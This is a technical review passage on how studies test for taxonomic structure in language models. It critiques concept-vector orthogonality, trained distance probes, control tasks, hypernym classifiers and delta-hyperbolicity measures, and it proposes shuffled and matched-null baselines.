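In the 70% test, about 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, whether the vectors are real or shuffled. The right angle remains only if these missing words project onto the parent vector about as far as the words used to estimate it. Park and colleagues' held-out projections show that this holds for the real vectors, where the projections are near 1, but not for the shuffled ones, where they are near 0. The held-out result and the 70% result are therefore largely the same finding measured in two ways.

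The likely reason is that words in the same category have something in common. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a part shared by the whole category and an individual part, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to one another. Averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the individual ones, so a different sample of words gives nearly the same average. If the average cosine between words is ρ, a held-out word projects on average to ρM/(ρM + 1 − ρ) for a sample of M words. With 100 words and an average cosine of 0.1, that is 0.92.

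With 1,000 words, an average cosine of 0.01 gives 0.91. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a resemblance this weak could not be detected in any single pair of words. The resemblance is real, because an average of 0.01 over half a million pairs is far beyond chance. But a broad concept can pass the test even if its words have very little in common.

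Park and colleagues also report an intervention, but it is not independent evidence. They add the direction from *plant* to *animal* to the hidden state and measure the change in log-odds between pairs of words. Animal words gain 5.1 over plant words on average, while reptile words move by only −0.06 relative to mammal words, with a standard deviation of 1.2. For a given pair, the change is the same in every context because it is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. The test also uses vectors estimated from complete lists and measures the effect on words from those lists.

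With plain averages, the mean gain for the target words equals the length of the difference between the two concept vectors, which is positive whenever the two averages differ. The mean change between two children is expected to be zero if their lists are random selections from the parent's. Shuffled vectors could therefore produce the same contrast, and the results table has no shuffled baseline to show how large that contrast would be.

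### Clusters or a hierarchy?

A shared component makes the mammal words a cluster, but it does not place that cluster inside a larger one for animals. Suppose a model has only a flat set of categories, and the average vectors for *mammal*, *tool* and *emotion* are perpendicular and equally long. An invented parent that covers all three, with equal numbers of words from each, has the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the step from it to *mammal* is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). These are the same numbers as in the *blegg* example, and the dot product of the parent vector and the step is zero.

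Each coordinate now stands for a whole category instead of a single token, so thinning the lists has little effect, because any large sample of mammal words has nearly the same average. The invented parent would also pass the random-parent control, because an unrelated category such as *vehicle* would give a cosine of −0.5. Passing both controls therefore shows that the child categories are real clusters, but not whether the parent is more than a list.

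A control for this would keep the real child categories and group them under invented parents. If the cosines were still near zero, hierarchical orthogonality would not be evidence for the parent level. Neither Park and colleagues nor Nava and Wyart report such a test. Their wrong-parent controls instead pair a child with a parent whose list generally does not contain it.

Similarity between siblings is better evidence for the parent level. In the flat example, siblings have a cosine of 0. If *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* instead shared an *animal* component equal in length to the component specific to each, every pair would have a cosine of 0.5. Siblings also largely avoid the nesting problem, since neither sibling's word list contains the other's.

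In Gemma, siblings have similar vectors, and Park and colleagues tested whether the similarity remained after they shuffled which vector belonged to which word. Parents and children were still similar after the shuffle, as expected when the parent's word list contains the child's. In the idealised case, their cosine would be 0.58 for a parent list three times as long as the child's. But the siblings became almost perpendicular, so their similarity in the real model depends on how vectors are matched to words. This suggests that Gemma groups words on more than one level, with mammals together and mammals near birds.

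A taxonomy predicts clusters within clusters, but it also has a direction, from general to specific, that the clusters don't show. The cosine between *mammal* and *bird* is the same in either order. The vector for the concept *animal* is built from the words below it, and the word "animal" need not have any special role. The researchers specify which concept is more general when they draw up the lists.

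How parent vectors are built also matters for newer results. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.72 between parent and child, near zero between the parent and the step to the child, and about −0.30 between the steps to two siblings. In the ideal layout, where each edge of the tree has its own coordinate, the sibling steps would be perpendicular. The paper interprets the negative value as a way of keeping siblings distinguishable. But if a parent vector is the average of its children's vectors, the steps to the children must sum to zero. With m equally distinct children, any two steps then have a cosine of −1/(m − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. A value of −0.30 would be evidence about the model only if the parent vectors were built independently of the children's.

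Gangloff avoids nested lists by using separate texts for each mathematical concept. With the estimator of Park and colleagues, the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts, so the angle was only slightly closer to a right angle for true parents. For vectors of equal length, these values correspond to a cosine of about 0.1 between parent and child and 0.02 between unrelated concepts.

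Gangloff's simpler concept vectors, the differences between average hidden states, came closer. Texts about a child concept projected onto the parent's vector 72% to 85% as far as the parent's own texts did; a right angle requires 100%. For ancestors two steps up, the figure fell to between 52% and 59%. Under inclusion, it should not fall, because a text about abelian groups is about groups however many levels lie between the two.

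Gangloff separated inclusion from closeness by matching pairs of a concept and its ancestor with unrelated pairs the same number of steps apart, using 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs in four models. The ancestor pair had the higher relative projection in only 49% to 55% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The projections also did not reliably show which concept in a pair was more general. These vectors reflect how close two concepts are, as clustering predicts, but not which one includes the other.

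The models represent more than these vectors capture, since a probe could detect whether an object is an instance of a structure. The matched comparison would work equally well on WordNet and Gemma's unembedding vectors, as long as the parent and child samples shared no words.

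## Probe capacity and memorised parents: what a trained probe can supply by itself

Estimating a concept vector takes only a list of words, but to train a distance probe, a researcher must also supply the number of WordNet edges between every two training words. Training then fits a linear map to make the model's vectors match those numbers. If the model has at least as many dimensions as there are training words, an exact match is almost always possible for any taxonomy, real or false.

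### Why a linear map can fit any tree

The method comes from the study of grammar. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes a linear map for the word vectors of ELMo and BERT, two early language models. After the mapping, joining the words of a sentence to their nearest neighbours roughly reproduces the tree a linguist would draw for it. The squared distance between two words, rather than the distance itself, matched the number of edges between them in the tree. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) explained why.

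Their proof extends the ideal layout to any tree. The root is at zero, and every other word is at its parent's position plus a unit vector of its own, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, two words m edges apart then have a squared distance of m. A tree of n words has n − 1 edges and needs n − 1 dimensions. For the seven-word tree, the coordinates are:

| Word | Coordinates |
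|---|---|
| organism | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| plant | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| animal | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| flower | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| tree | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| fish | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

Plain distances cannot match this tree. *Bird* and *fish* are each one edge from *animal* and two edges from each other, so *animal* would have to be the midpoint between them. For the same reason, it would have to be the midpoint between *bird* and *organism*. *Fish* and *organism* would then be the same point, although they are two edges apart. Dawes and colleagues use plain distances on binary trees with three or seven nodes. By this argument, only the three-node trees can fit exactly.

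The model's vectors need very little structure for a probe to produce this layout. Subtracting the vector for *organism* from the other six gives six differences, whatever the seven vectors are. If these differences are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some matrix B sends each to its row in the table. With the differences as the rows of H and the table's rows as the rows of Y, one such matrix is B = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y. Six unrelated vectors in six or more dimensions are almost always independent.

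Three of the words show this in numbers. Suppose the row vectors for *animal*, *bird* and *fish* are (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying them by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) sends *bird* to (1, 0) and *fish* to (0, 1), which exactly fits a taxonomy in which both are children of *animal*. Multiplying them instead by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 2) sends *bird* to (1, 0) and *fish* to (1, 1), which exactly fits a false taxonomy in which a fish is a kind of bird.

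Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so a probe could fit up to 2,049 words exactly, more than Park and colleagues' 593 noun synsets. The probe could score perfectly on those synsets even with the words shuffled, so its fit on training words is not evidence of a taxonomy.

Limiting the probe's output to fewer dimensions helps less than one might expect, because an exact fit needs one dimension per edge but an approximate fit needs far fewer. Coenen and colleagues define a "random branch embedding", which replaces the exact fit's perpendicular unit vectors with random vectors of average squared length 1. The squared distance between words m edges apart is then m on average. The paper's formula for the spread seems to be wrong. The difference between the two words' vectors is a sum of m random vectors, so each of its d coordinates has variance m/d, and its squared length has a standard deviation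 of m√(2/d). That is about 3% of m in 2,048 dimensions and 10% in 200. A 200-dimensional probe can therefore place one or two thousand words approximately correctly in an arbitrary tree, as long as the model's vectors have enough dimensions for the map to exist.

Coenen and colleagues plotted BERT's mapped vectors for one sentence beside the exact layout, a random branch embedding and purely random points. BERT's plot resembled the exact and random branch layouts, partly because the probe was trained to reproduce tree distances.

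The same paper also tests how much training improves a probe's accuracy at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words from BERT's vectors. With 768 dimensions, a trained probe was right 71.3% of the time and a random matrix of the same shape was right 70.7% of the time. With 16 dimensions, the figures were 65.3% and 61.0%. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on training the probe, and a random matrix would be an easy baseline to run for WordNet probes as well.

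### What a shuffled taxonomy should score

The remedy is to test the probe on something it has not seen, but not every split of the data does this. If a researcher trains on 20 of the 21 pairs in the seven-word tree and tests on *flower* and *bird*, an exact fit to the training pairs fixes everything except the angle between the last step to *flower* and the last step to *bird*. The squared distance between the two words must then be between 2 and 6, and it equals the correct value, 4, if the two steps are at right angles. In a large tree, an uncertainty of two edges either way has little effect on the score. The training data therefore leaks information about a held-out pair if both of its words appear in other pairs.

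Pairs of one training word and one unseen word also leak information, though much less. *Organism* is on average 1.7 edges from the other words and *flower* is 2.7, so a probe that has memorised a word's place in the taxonomy can predict its distance to an unseen word slightly better than chance.

When both words are new to the probe, memorising the places of individual words no longer helps, but the probe can still memorise the places of whole groups. Suppose a model puts *sparrow* near *robin* and *chisel* near *hammer*, but has no hierarchy above such groups. With a few hundred groups and 2,048 dimensions, a linear map can send each group's average to any position. *Robin* may be new to the probe, but it will land near *sparrow*, whose place the probe has learned. A probe trained on a false taxonomy that put sparrows next to hammers would therefore score about as well as one trained on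 the real taxonomy.

The table gives the correlation to expect from a probe trained and tested on the same shuffled taxonomy, assuming that the model groups siblings together and has at least as many dimensions as there are training words.

| Test pairs | Each word moved at random | Sibling groups kept together and moved as wholes |
|---|---|---|
| The training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| New pairs of training words | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
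| A training word and a new word | A little above 0 | High |
| Two new words with siblings in training | About 0 | High |
| Two new words from a branch left out of training | About 0 | Above 0, because siblings are still close together |

The fourth row matters most in practice. If a researcher holds out random words and shuffles every word individually, the probe will score near zero on the shuffled tree and well on the real one. That gap would show that the model has categories, but the probe could still have supplied their arrangement. To test the arrangement, the researcher can hold out a whole branch, such as everything under *bird*, and check the distances inside it. The matching baseline is a shuffle that moves each sibling group as a unit.

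The zeros also depend on shuffling words without regard to their level in the tree. If the shuffle moves words only within their own level, a probe may still do better than chance on new words, because a vector can encode how general a word is without encoding which branch it belongs to.

### Control tasks and what became of them

Hewitt and Liang made the same argument for labels on single words. Their control task assigns each word a random label, so a probe can at best memorise the labels of words seen in training and guess the rest. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The 21.6-point gain on the control reflects a greater capacity to memorise, which added only 0.1 points on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control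 score to 80.6% with almost no loss on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

The same experiments show why an untrained network is a different control. A linear probe on an untrained network, which received ELMo's context-free word vectors as input, reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, 0.9 points below a probe on ELMo's first layer. This small gap may understate what ELMo learned about parts of speech from context, because the probe on the untrained network also did better on the control task, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words.

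*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) extends the control task to numerical targets, which a distance probe needs. Its probes learn geographical facts, and the control error is the average error over ten permutations of the targets. The score is one minus the ratio of the real error to the control error. If a WordNet probe were off by 1.5 edges on the real tree and by 2 on a shuffled one, its score would be 0.25.

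*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels cannot be in the model's vectors and must therefore be in the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its result on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The objection has some force, because a vector that identifies its word contains everything needed to look up the word's label. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can read word identity from the vectors.

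More recent controls target a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover an answer. Early states do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. An equivalent control for WordNet would shuffle words only among others that are equally deep in the tree and equally common.

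### Classifiers that learn half of the relation

Memorisation can also make a classifier appear to recognise hypernymy in tests that use word pairs. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that receive the vectors of two words, x and y, and decide whether x implies y, as *cat* implies *animal*, in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They used five datasets, not all restricted to hypernyms, and nine sets of word vectors built from Wikipedia.

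The first classifier was given only the identity of the word in the y position, with no information about its meaning or about x. On the BLESS dataset, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.960, matching the best classifier with real word vectors. It had learned that a pair ending in *animal* is usually true. On the other four datasets, real vectors raised the F1 score by between 0.07 and 0.16.

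Levy and colleagues then divided the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both training and test. They had to discard about half of each dataset because those pairs mixed a training word with a test word. The best score on BLESS fell to 0.665. A classifier given only the vector of y scored 0.637, and on four of the five datasets ignoring x lowered the score by less than 0.05. On two datasets, plain cosine similarity scored higher than every trained classifier.

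Because the training and test sets had no words in common, the classifiers could not have memorised y. Levy and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had instead learned to recognise a "prototypical hypernym", a word that typically names a category. They tested this by recombining words from the true test pairs into false ones, such as *banana* and *animal*. A classifier that had learned the relation would reject these, but the classifiers accepted them at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true pairs.

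A linear classifier on the two vectors placed end to end scores a pair by adding a number for x to a number for y, with no term for how x and y relate. If *banana* looks like an instance and *animal* looks like a category, the pair scores well even though a banana is not an animal. The signs of a category were often visible in the text, where words such as *other*, *such* and *including* next to y raised its score, presumably because people write "animals such as cats". Adding a term for the similarity of x and y lowered the factor from 0.935 to 0.618, but overall accuracy improved only slightly.

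Later papers on hypernym detection cite this result as a reason to doubt trained classifiers, and some have returned to measures that need no training. The test with recombined pairs remains useful for newer methods. Sakata and colleagues apply a version of it to their linear maps from child to parent. The maps' accuracy falls from at least 0.74 to below 0.02 when the test children receive one another's parents.

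Distance probes have a shortcut of the same kind. The number of edges between two words in a tree is the sum of their depths minus twice the depth of their lowest shared hypernym. Each depth is a property of a single word, so only the last term depends on the pair. In the seven-word tree, guessing the average distance for each pair from the words' levels alone, without knowing their branches, gives a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true distances. In WordNet, most random pairs of nouns share only a very general hypernym such as *entity*, so the last term is usually small and depth could account for much of a probe's score.

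### Two probes of WordNet distance

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied the grammar probe to WordNet. They used BERT-large's word vectors to predict the WordNet distances between nouns, and between verbs, in the same English sentence. At the best layer, the predicted distances had a rank correlation of 0.816 with the true ones.

They also trained a probe on randomly generated trees and scored it on its own training data. It reached only 0.242, so they concluded that the probes did not memorise much. This test probably underestimates how much a probe could memorise from WordNet. Their random trees, like their grammar trees, seem to belong to individual sentences, so a word's place in one sentence does not predict its place in the next. In WordNet, *dog* is always in the same place. They also split the data by sentence, so a word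 in the test sentences may also occur in the training sentences. A fairer baseline would be a shuffled WordNet in which *dog* keeps the same wrong place throughout.

Their main proposal was to split the linear map into a rotation and a separate scaling of each dimension. This is mathematically equivalent to the original probe, but in training it lowered the score on random trees to 0.220 and the WordNet score only to 0.803. It also showed which dimensions each task used. When the researchers trained probes for several tasks together at one layer, the WordNet depth probe used 20 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions. The distance probe used 131, including 18 of those 20. So the distance probe did read depth, as expected from the formula, but it evidently used much more.

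Orhan and colleagues use a stricter split. They collected 35,352 noun synsets and chose the least ambiguous word they could for each. They then searched for a split that puts 20% of every category's members in the test set, and scored the probe only on pairs of test words. The probe has 200 output dimensions. The models include Llama 2 and Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints.

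Under these conditions the correlations are much lower than for BERT. The best layer of Pythia-1.4B scored 0.29, and Llama 2 scored 0.42 with 7 billion parameters and 0.415 with 13 billion. These probes had to place unfamiliar words among all nouns, without a sentence around them, so the lower scores do not show that the newer models encode less about kinds.

Every category in the test set also has members in the training set, so the probe may have learned where the categories belong in WordNet, with the model supplying only the resemblance between words of the same category. Memorising single words cannot explain the scores, because the test words are new. Probe capacity is also less of a worry at this scale. Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 dimensions for some 28,000 training words, so a linear fit to random targets would explain only about 7% of their variance, even on the training data.

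Orhan and colleagues tested both text and speech models, but ran most of their controls on the speech models. They compared a trained speech network with an untrained one, and networks trained on English speech with others trained on French, music or environmental sounds. A large network trained on French scored 0.126, against 0.147 for one of the same size trained on English. The French network cannot have learned the meanings of English nouns, so Orhan and colleagues attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound. Words that sound alike can also be close in WordNet, as *dog* and *hunting dog* are.

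Shared tokens cause the same problem in text. They might explain all of the smallest Pythia model's score of 0.118, which is slightly lower than the French speech network's, but they are unlikely to explain a score of 0.42. An untrained text network would measure their contribution directly. Orhan and colleagues don't report one, though they do track a Pythia model's score through training, which partly makes up for this.

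Orhan and colleagues also have no separate static embeddings, such as word2vec, for comparison. The text models' lowest layers, which are closest to fixed token vectors, scored worse than the middle ones, and Orhan and colleagues conclude that the models compute the semantic layout over several steps. But many nouns consist of several tokens, which the lowest layers have not yet combined, so the improvement in the middle layers may come from combining tokens into words rather than from arranging kinds. Testing a word2vec vector for each whole word would distinguish these explanations, and Nava and Wyart give reason to expect that it would do well.

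The most serious omission is a control with a shuffled tree, moving either individual words or whole sibling groups. There is also no baseline that uses only each word's depth. Two other results suggest that depth is not the whole explanation, because knowing a word's depth would not help much with either. Words in the same category tend to have neighbouring vectors in the text models, and a second probe, trained only to bring directly linked words closer together than unlinked ones, ranked the true neighbours better than the distance probe did.

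The paper's plots are weaker evidence. A two-dimensional map of 607 mammal words shows dogs, cats, primates and whales in separate regions, but it plots training and test words together. A probe trained on the mammals alone would have more input dimensions than words, so it could place every training word to match WordNet.

### A fuller set of controls, on a simpler question

The most thorough controls in recent work were applied to a probe that predicts categories instead of distances. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M develop during training. For each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, they trained a linear probe on two-thirds of the vectors and tested it on the rest. Median test accuracy was 49.9% before the model was trained and 87.4% at the end of its training, where chance is 50%. The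 probes start near chance, as the argument about new words predicts, because an untrained unembedding vector has no connection with the vectors of related words, so nothing a probe memorises can help it classify the held-out vectors.

He and colleagues then repeated the test with a split by dictionary form, so that *dog* and *Dog* could not be on opposite sides. The final accuracy fell to 84.1%, so about three points of the original score came from near-duplicates, which a random split of tokens does not reveal.

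Three more controls dealt with superficial properties. The first probe was given only each token's frequency, length, vector length, spacing and type. The second was trained on random sets of tokens that matched the real categories in these properties, and the third on labels shuffled among similar tokens. The first probe did well on some categories early in training, but the real probes had higher median accuracy from step 512 onwards. By step 1,000, the real probes scored above the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffled labels on all 35 categories.

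These results are strong evidence that the unembedding vectors hold information about kinds beyond frequency and spelling. But the categories formed a flat list, and the probes learned each one separately. Nobody has yet tested a WordNet distance probe with the same controls.

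## Distance concentration: why random points can look like a tree

High dimension makes unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular and the distances between them nearly equal. Equal distances fit a tree perfectly, so unrelated vectors can have a low delta-hyperbolicity, which is zero for an exact tree. Several researchers have taken low values as evidence of hierarchy. The measure is appealing because it involves no training, whereas a trained probe can supply much of a tree by itself.

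### Four points and three sums

Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. Each split gives one sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. If the three sums are S₁ ≥ S₂ ≥ S₃, delta is (S₁ − S₂)/2.

In the seven-word tree, *organism* and *flower* are two edges apart, and so are *bird* and *fish*, so this pairing has a sum of 4. The other two pairings each give 2 + 4 = 6, so delta is zero. The two larger sums are equal because every path from *organism* or *flower* to *bird* or *fish* crosses the edge between *organism* and *animal*. Both of those pairings therefore count that edge twice, while the first pairing doesn't count it at all. For any four points of a tree, the two largest sums are equal, and S₁ − S₃ is twice the length of the path separating the two pairs.

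| Four points | S₁, S₂, S₃ | Delta | Delta ÷ largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *organism*, *flower*, *bird*, *fish* | 6, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Corners of a square with sides of 1 | 2.83, 2, 2 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Four points, all 1 apart | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The original definition uses the largest delta among all quadruples in a data set, but many researchers report the average. Most then divide by the diameter, which is the largest distance in the set, and some double the result so that it can range from 0 to 1. These choices change the reported value a good deal. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, computed distances between 32 models from their responses to 10,000 prompts. For the same distances, the average relative delta was 0.015 and the largest was 0.125.

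### Equal distances make a star

If every pair of points is the same distance c apart, the distances match those in a star, a tree where each point is joined to a central hub by its own branch of length c/2. As a taxonomy, the star would make every word a direct child of a single root. Delta is zero for both the star and WordNet, so it cannot distinguish them.

Random points in high dimension are almost equally far apart, like the leaves of a star tree with equal branches. Suppose each point has d independent coordinates from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, where |x| is the length of x. It averages 2d, so a typical distance is √(2d). The distances have a standard deviation of about 1, however large d is. In 2,048 dimensions, nearly all of them are between 61 and 67.

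Each of the three sums includes each point once, so the lengths of the four vectors add nearly the same amount to all three. The sums differ because the dot products add an independent random term to each, with a standard deviation of about 1. Among three independent standard normal numbers, the largest exceeds the middle one by 3/(2√π), or 0.85, on average. The average delta is half of that, 0.42, and dividing by √(2d) gives about 0.3/√d.

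| Dimensions | Average delta ÷ typical distance | The same, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 2,048 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 4,096 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Dividing by the diameter instead of a typical distance lowers these values slightly, and unequal variances raise them. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, d in the formula becomes the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which acts as an effective number of dimensions. The largest delta should exceed the table's values, since for random points the largest delta among 50,000 quadruples is about six times the average.

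Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, use Gaussian points to warn against reading a small delta as a sign of hyperbolic space. When they scale the points so that all distances approach √2, delta approaches zero even though the space is still flat. In a tree, the paths joining three equidistant points all meet at their midpoints. Three of these Gaussian points instead form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the midpoints of its sides are about √2/2 apart. They also find that in random networks whose nodes all have the same number of links, typical triangles grow fatter as the network grows, while the average delta stays small. Their proof of the delta result uses little besides the narrow spread of the distances.

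A real hierarchy can have a higher delta than random points. In the ideal layout, each edge of the tree has its own coordinate, and the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them. But delta is normally computed from unsquared distances. The three distance sums for *plant*, *organism*, *animal* and *bird* are then 2.83, 2.73 and 2, so delta is about 0.05 instead of the zero that squared distances would give. Averaged over all 35 quadruples of the seven words and divided by the diameter, delta is 0.018, compared with an average of 0.007 for random points in 2,048 dimensions. A low delta is therefore not enough to show a taxonomy, and a perfectly laid-out taxonomy need not have one.

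Dividing S₁ − S₂ by S₁ − S₃ would remove most of the effect of dimension. For random points, both gaps shrink together relative to the distances as dimension grows, and the ratio averages one half in any dimension. In a tree with real branches, S₁ − S₃ stays large and the ratio is zero. Researchers could also compute the ratio from squared distances to test the ideal layout fairly.

### Low readings without a random baseline

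*Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a relative delta of about 1% as strong evidence that its data form a hierarchy. Zhong and colleagues collected 6,514 social media posts on four topics, and annotators labelled each for emotion, thinking style, stance and intent. Language models often predicted single labels correctly but rarely all four; GPT-4o got all four right for about 5.7% of posts. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to "cognitive crowding", arguing that mental states form a hierarchy and that the flat space of a language model has too little room for the hierarchy's branches.

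Zhong and colleagues average delta, double it and divide by the diameter, which gives 0.0101 to 0.0107 across the topics. Random points with equal variance in every direction would give the same values in roughly 3,100 to 3,500 dimensions. The paper does not specify which vectors were measured, but its network takes in vectors of 4,096 dimensions and projects them to 512. In 4,096 dimensions, random points would give 0.009, so the reported values would be slightly less tree-like than chance. In 512 dimensions, random points would give 0.026, and the reported values would be well below chance. The paper reports no random baseline for these values, and without one, values near 0.01 are not evidence of a tree. A suitable baseline would also have to match the variances of the real vectors, since a few dominant directions could raise the chance value several times over.

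The argument that flat space lacks room is weak for a different reason. Zhong and colleagues prove that the radius needed in d-dimensional flat space grows at least as fast as the number of states raised to the power 1/d. Their labels allow 9 × 8 × 3 × 7 = 1,512 combinations. With d = 4,096, that factor is only 1.002, so flat space of this dimension has plenty of room. Their hyperbolic training method predicted all four labels for 15.5% of posts, against 12.2% for a version in flat space. The gain supports the method, but it could have causes other than a hierarchy in the data.

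Qiao and colleagues also report their average of 0.015 without a random baseline, though they interpret it more cautiously, as approximate tree-likeness with local departures. An outlier can lower this average. In their data, GPT-2, an old model, is 88.5 from the other models on average, while the closest two models are only 6.8 apart. The diameter of 111.8 probably involves GPT-2. One distant point can therefore shrink the relative delta of every quadruple, including those that don't contain it.

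### An atlas with values above the maximum

The hidden-state atlas by Yang and colleagues is the largest survey of delta in language models, with 818,904 measurements from ten models. Each measurement uses the hidden states of all tokens in one prompt at one layer. Delta is estimated from 2,000 sampled quadruples and divided by the diameter. The prompts come from four test sets covering mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness.

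Yang and colleagues conclude that layer depth matters most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median relative delta is 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers for all four test sets. It falls to 0.549–0.676 at the final layer, which they interpret as a move towards tree-like structure. Across the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final-layer medians range from 0.405 to 0.694.

The formula printed in the atlas cannot produce any of these values. The triangle inequality implies that S₁ is at most S₂ + S₃, and therefore at most twice S₂. Delta is then at most a quarter of S₁. Since S₁ is at most twice the diameter, delta is at most half the diameter, so the relative value cannot exceed 0.5, whatever the distances are.

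The limit is lower still for the Euclidean distances that Yang and colleagues use. Let p and q be the two distances that make up S₁. By Ptolemy's inequality, pq is at most the sum of the products of the distances in the other two pairings. Two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal, so pq is at most (S₂² + S₃²)/4, and hence at most S₂²/2. If p and q both equal the diameter D, S₂ must be at least √2·D, and delta is at most (2D − √2·D)/2. A smaller p or q lowers the limit. The relative value therefore cannot exceed 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, which is the value for a square.

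Every median in the atlas is above the limit of 0.293. Doubling delta would raise the limit only to 0.586, which is still below the middle-layer values and several of the final-layer values. Yang and colleagues describe no other estimator, so the numbers must come from a calculation that differs from the printed one. They cannot be compared with the values for a tree, a square or random points. A lower number may not even mean "more tree-like", because that is true only if the calculated value rises and falls with delta.

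The atlas has several controls, but none settles this. Yang and colleagues grouped prompts by length and found that length did not explain the differences between models. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B with its programming version on 50 code prompts. The programming model had the lower value on all 50 prompts and on 45 of the 50 generated answers. This result held for cosine distances, unit-length vectors and centred vectors. With unit-length vectors, the gap between the two models was 0.308, which is larger than the full range the printed formula allows. The two models therefore differ in some consistent way, but it is unknown what the value measures.

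Yang and colleagues also mention a randomly initialized network as initial evidence that the results depend on training, but they give no figures for it. They don't compare any of their measurements with Gaussian points. Even with that comparison, we could learn little about WordNet from them, because the points are the tokens of a single prompt. If the prompt is a program, for example, nested brackets could make the distances between tokens tree-like, which would have no bearing on whether *dog* is under *mammal*.

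### A null with the same covariance

Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, provides the baseline that the other studies lack. The main null is a cloud of Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance as the word vectors. It preserves how much the vectors vary in each direction but removes clusters and any other structure not captured by the covariance. Quigley computes each statistic on the real vectors and on ten random clouds, then divides the difference by the standard deviation among the clouds.

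The vectors come from GloVe and Word2Vec, two sets of word embeddings with 300 dimensions. Quigley sampled 2,000 words from the 100,000 most frequent in each, with equal numbers from ten frequency bands, and scaled every vector to length 1. Apart from delta, the statistics describe each word's surroundings:

- Local dimension measures how fast neighbours accumulate with distance. If doubling the distance gives eight times as many neighbours, the dimension is 3.
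- Ollivier–Ricci curvature, as used here, measures how much the neighbourhoods of two adjacent words overlap.
- Forman–Ricci curvature comes from a network that links each word to its nearest neighbours. It falls when the linked words have many other links and rises when they have neighbours in common. A strongly negative value can suggest a few hubs joined by bridges.
- The largest number of links at any one word shows whether the network has hubs.

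| Statistic | GloVe | Matched null | Word2Vec | Matched null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delta ÷ diameter | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| Most links at one word | 257 | 195 | 113 | 83 |
| Local dimension | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Forman–Ricci curvature | −51.7 | −58.8 | −25.9 | −38.6 |

Delta is 1.3 standard deviations below the null for GloVe and 2.0 for Word2Vec, so it does not meet Quigley's threshold of 3. Even that threshold is lenient, because two samples of words from the same embedding differed by that much. Allowing for this would raise the threshold to about 7. Delta was below the null in all the samples of individual words, so a test that pooled many samples might still find a small effect.

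GloVe's delta is 3.7 standard deviations higher than expected for Gaussian points with equal variance in every direction, so the vectors look less tree-like than those random points. Compared with the matched null, they look slightly more tree-like. The result reverses because the vectors' variance is not equal in every direction.

A comparison with the matched null can miss a taxonomy, however, because a taxonomy can affect the covariance. In the ideal layout of a large tree, the coordinate for *animal* separates a large group of words from the rest, while the coordinate for a single species is zero for all words but one. The *animal* coordinate therefore has much more variance, and a matched Gaussian cloud keeps this difference. Quigley's result means that delta provides no evidence of a tree beyond the covariance, but the vectors may still contain a taxonomy. Keeping the vectors fixed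 and shuffling the words within the tree would test for one more directly.

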